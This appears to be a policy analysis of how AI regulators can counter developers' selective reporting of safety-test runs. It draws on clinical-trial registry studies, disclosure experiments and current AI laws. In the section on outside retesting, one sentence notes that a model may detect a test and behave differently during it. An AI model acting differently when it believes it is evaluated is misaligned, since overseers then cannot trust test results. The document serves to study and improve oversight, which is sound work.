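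DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%) and at any time for 2,686 (63.8%), leaving 1,523 unreported. The on-time share had stopped improving in July 2018. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and the US government's own trials had the lowest compliance rate, at 31.4%. But overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported.

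DeVito and colleagues point to the apparent absence of any enforcement, though there has been a little since. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. In March 2026 the agency also wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results. According to the FDA (2026), 29.6% of probably covered trials had no results reported. That is lower than the 36.2% DeVito and colleagues found, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of trial.

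The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold think that is true of a limited number and that most lapses come from missed deadlines, staff turnover or confusion over who was responsible. The cause matters because it affects what a regulator can infer from a missing result. A registry ought to restore the unraveling argument, because everyone can see that a result exists and is missing, so a regulator could assume the worst. But if many honest sponsors also fail to report, a missing result could again have an innocent explanation, and dishonest sponsors can hide among the honest ones.

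Late registration is another weakness. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered only 64% of them prospectively, and 46% had summary results in the registry. A developer that could register runs after seeing their scores would leave out the bad ones.

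An AI registry would have one advantage over clinical trial registries, because software can log a run and submit its score automatically, which leaves few innocent reasons for a missing score. But unreported runs would be harder to detect. Hospitals and patients know when a clinical trial has taken place, whereas a developer can repeat a safety test on its own computers without any outsider noticing. A registry that depends on the developer to declare its runs would probably miss the ones that matter most.

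### Requiring more results

If the regulator can't get every result, it can ask for several. Farina and colleagues warn that a rule requiring senders to show exactly K results does little when they hold many more than K. The rule stops senders from showing fewer than K, but hardly any do so in that situation. When senders in their experiment could show one letter out of ten, only one message in 510 was empty. Senders distorted the evidence by choosing which letter to show, and the rule would still let them choose.

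Another policy is to raise K, the number of letters a sender shows, but its value depended heavily on the size of the pool. When senders had ten letters to choose from, a perfect reader could have removed 18% of the receiver's initial uncertainty with one letter and 67% with three. With fifty letters to choose from, the figures were 14% and 15%. The actual receivers did no better with three letters from fifty than with one.

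The same thing happens with pass-or-fail tests. Of the two earlier models, the safe one passes 95% of runs and the unsafe one passes half. If the developer does only three runs and the model passes all of them, the regulator's belief that the model is safe rises from 50% to 87%. If the developer reports three passes picked from ten runs, the belief rises only to 51%, because the unsafe model passes at least three of ten runs 95% of the time.

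A few extra scores help the regulator far more on a fine scale. The next table gives the remaining variance when the developer must report its highest scores and the regulator knows the number of runs.

| Scores reported | Normal noise, 10 runs | Normal noise, 100 runs | Exponential noise, 10 runs | Exponential noise, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
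| 3 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The improvement is greatest with exponential noise, because a regulator with three scores can use only the lowest without losing information. How far the other two lie above it depends only on luck.

Farina and colleagues found that raising K always helps the receiver in theory, but they note that it may not help in practice if K is limited by the receiver's time. They suggest compressing the evidence instead, as nutrition labels do. Compression suits test scores especially well because, if the noise is normal, a regulator can learn as much about true safety from the average of ten runs as from the ten separate scores, and the average takes no longer to read than one score. The regulator would still need a complete record to verify that the average covers every run.

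### Taking the choice away from the developer

A regulator that doesn't trust the developer's choice can draw a run at random from the developer's log, and then it doesn't need to correct the score or know anything about the noise. But with normal noise, a random run's score has nearly three times the variance of the best of ten, so this method makes sense mainly when the noise has a thick upper tail or the regulator can't tell whether the developer ran the test once or ten times. The log must also be complete, because deleting low scores before the draw would bias the result upward.

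Di Tillio and colleagues analyse a procedure from jury trials in which two parties with opposing biases, the prosecution and the defence, may each strike out some jurors. If both strike the ones they like least, the juror in the middle remains. A regulator could let the developer strike four of nine runs and a critic of the developer strike four others. With normal noise, the middle run leaves a variance of 2.7 and needs no subtraction. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, whatever the shape of the noise within their model, a random run can't be better than the middle one for every approve-or-reject decision.

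Running the test again is more reliable than either. Three new runs give a variance of 5.3, slightly below that of the developer's corrected best-of-ten score, and combining them with that score reduces the variance to 2.7. Repeating the developer's procedure would still reproduce the grader's leniency and any weakness in the set-up, so outside testing helps the regulator more if the tester also chooses the grader and the tools. It helps little if the model detects the test and behaves differently during it.

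*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) tested whether it matters who chooses the evidence. A sender held two cards, each worth 1 to 9, and claimed a value for each. The receiver wanted to accept the hand only if the cards added up to at least 11, while the sender always wanted acceptance. In one version the receiver saw no card before deciding, in another the receiver chose one card to check, and in a third the sender chose one to reveal.

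Receivers decided correctly 52% of the time without evidence, 78% when they chose the card and 77% when the sender did. In a second set of sessions, where 9 was enough for a good hand, the figures were 64%, 87% and 83%. The difference between receiver-chosen and sender-chosen cards was not statistically significant in either set.

When senders chose which card to reveal, they almost always showed the higher one, and receivers allowed for this by demanding a high value. Receivers who chose the card themselves checked the higher claim about two-thirds of the time, and they caught a false value in 30% of the cases where the sender claimed a good hand.

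This result is only partly reassuring about a developer choosing what to show. Every receiver knew that there were two cards, so a high card had a clear meaning. If the sender had secretly drawn from a deck of unknown size until it got a 9, a receiver would have learned much less from the sender's choice. Receivers also fell significantly short of the best theoretical outcome when the sender chose, but not when they chose themselves.

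### Fixing the decision rule in advance

The regulator can bind itself too, by announcing before any testing how it will respond to each possible report. This would let it threaten to refuse models it would later be tempted to approve. But according to Burdea and colleagues, Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein showed that in games like the one with two cards, some equilibrium without commitment always gives the receiver the same payoff as its best binding rule. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a similar 2017 result by Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry for senders that choose which evidence to disclose.

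A binding rule can still help by settling which equilibrium the two sides play. When the sender picks the card, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver learns nothing useful, and neither side can change that alone. A published rule, such as approving only models that reach a stated score, gives both sides the same expectation. It also keeps a regulator from being too lenient. When senders claimed a good hand and truthfully revealed a 6, receivers accepted more than 40% of the time, although they would have done better to refuse. Burdea and colleagues found that one of Glazer and Rubinstein's optimal rules would have been close to the best response to senders' actual behavior.

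Glazer and Rubinstein's senders want acceptance whatever the truth, but the conclusion changes if the developer partly agrees with the regulator. Suppose the developer knows θ, has ten runs and wants 0.45 points more than the regulator would grant. In equilibrium it selects a run 4.55 points above the truth on average, and after the subtraction the regulator's average squared error is about 1.5. Now suppose the regulator commits to adding 0.45 points to whatever score it receives. The developer then gets the decision it wants by sending the run closest to the truth, and the regulator's error falls to about 0.6, even though the rule is deliberately a little too generous. With a gap of 5 points, the same approach would make no sense, because the generosity alone would add 25 to the average squared error.

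In a pre-analysis plan, the developer states before testing which version of the model and the test it will use, how many runs it will do and how it will combine the scores, and the regulator commits to basing its decision on that plan. Maximilian Kasy and Jann Spiess study such plans in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, with a drug company and its regulator as one example. Letting the company choose the analysis is valuable because it may know better than the regulator which one will be informative, but it has to choose before it can see which one the data happens to favour. For hypothesis tests, Kasy and Spiess show that the best rules use a valid test fixed in advance and treat any statistic in the plan that the company fails to report as having its worst possible value.

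The worst-case assumption removes the reward for omitting low scores. If the developer has committed to reporting the average of ten runs and omits the score of 80, the regulator counts the missing score as zero. The average then falls from 85.6 to 77.6, so the developer reports all ten.

A registered plan works less well if the developer has already tried the tests in private. The developer in the earlier example ran ten versions of a test, some easier than others, and its best score was 7.7 points too high on average. If it registers the winning version and runs it again, the new score no longer includes the luck of the first run, but it is still about 2.8 points too high on average because the winning version tends to be an easier one. The regulator can remove this remaining error only by choosing the version itself or by comparing the winning version's difficulty with that of the others.

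### A reason to ask for less

Every rule so far suits a regulator that wants as much information as it can get. Di Tillio and colleagues show that a regulator may want less when reading results is expensive. In their Proposition 2, the evaluator decides how many results are produced and how many it will read, and pays for both. If producing results is cheap enough and the hazard rate of the noise rises without limit, as with normal noise, the best arrangement always involves selection. The best plan without selection is to read some number of random results. A single result picked from a large enough pool is more informative than those results together, and it is cheaper to read.

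In Proposition 4, the evaluator lets the sender decide how much to submit. Unraveling leads the sender to submit everything, and the evaluator has to do the work of reading it all. Under similar conditions, the evaluator does better by committing to look at only one result. This limit also gives the sender a reason to do more runs, because only the best one counts, whereas full disclosure may lead it to do fewer.

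Suppose a regulator's staff have time to read only five long transcripts of an AI agent at work. With normally distributed noise, one transcript that the developer picked as its best of a hundred is worth slightly more than five random ones. This doesn't hold with logistic noise, where a selected transcript is never worth more than two random ones, or with pass-or-fail results from a large pool. The regulator must also be able to work out the size of the pool. Di Tillio and colleagues acknowledge that more than slight uncertainty about it tends to harm the evaluator.

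Numerical scores take almost no effort to read, so the argument makes most sense as advice about which transcripts people should read after the regulator has received every score.

### What current law asks for

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says that the transparency reports summarise the results of risk assessments and any third-party evaluations, and that developers must also submit regular summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk.

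Requiring a summary lets the developer choose what to summarise. The law doesn't require developers to report every result or the number of runs, and they must disclose the role of outside evaluators but don't have to use any. An outline of the bill from August 2025, in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), includes a ban on false statements. The final text forbids statements about catastrophic risk that are "materially false or misleading", unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. Publishing the best of ten runs as though it were typical might count as misleading, but a prosecutor would first have to learn about the other nine. A prosecutor may be most likely to learn about them from a whistleblower protected by the law.

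New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature originally passed required developers to record the tests and results they used in their safety assessments, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Those records would help an outside tester, although a developer could say it never "used" the runs it discarded. Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

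The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator more power to find out what a report omits. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods and document the results. The Act doesn't say how many runs they must do or report, but the European Commission can demand further information and fine a developer whose answer is incomplete or misleading. It can also test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission could therefore ask a developer how many times it ran a test, and fine it for leaving out nine runs even if the reported score was genuine.

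The code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closest to the rules described here. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Signatories agree to describe how they ran and scored their evaluations and to draw out a model's full abilities, which addresses the problem of weak testing. They also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already known to be safe or they search and can't find an evaluator.

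The code also asks for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples let a regulator check whether the grader was too lenient, but they reveal little about the score. If a model fails on 14% of the items in a run, five random items will include no failures almost half the time. The samples also don't undo the developer's selection if they all come from the run it chose to report. To undo that selection, the developer would have to draw samples from all its runs and state how many runs there were.
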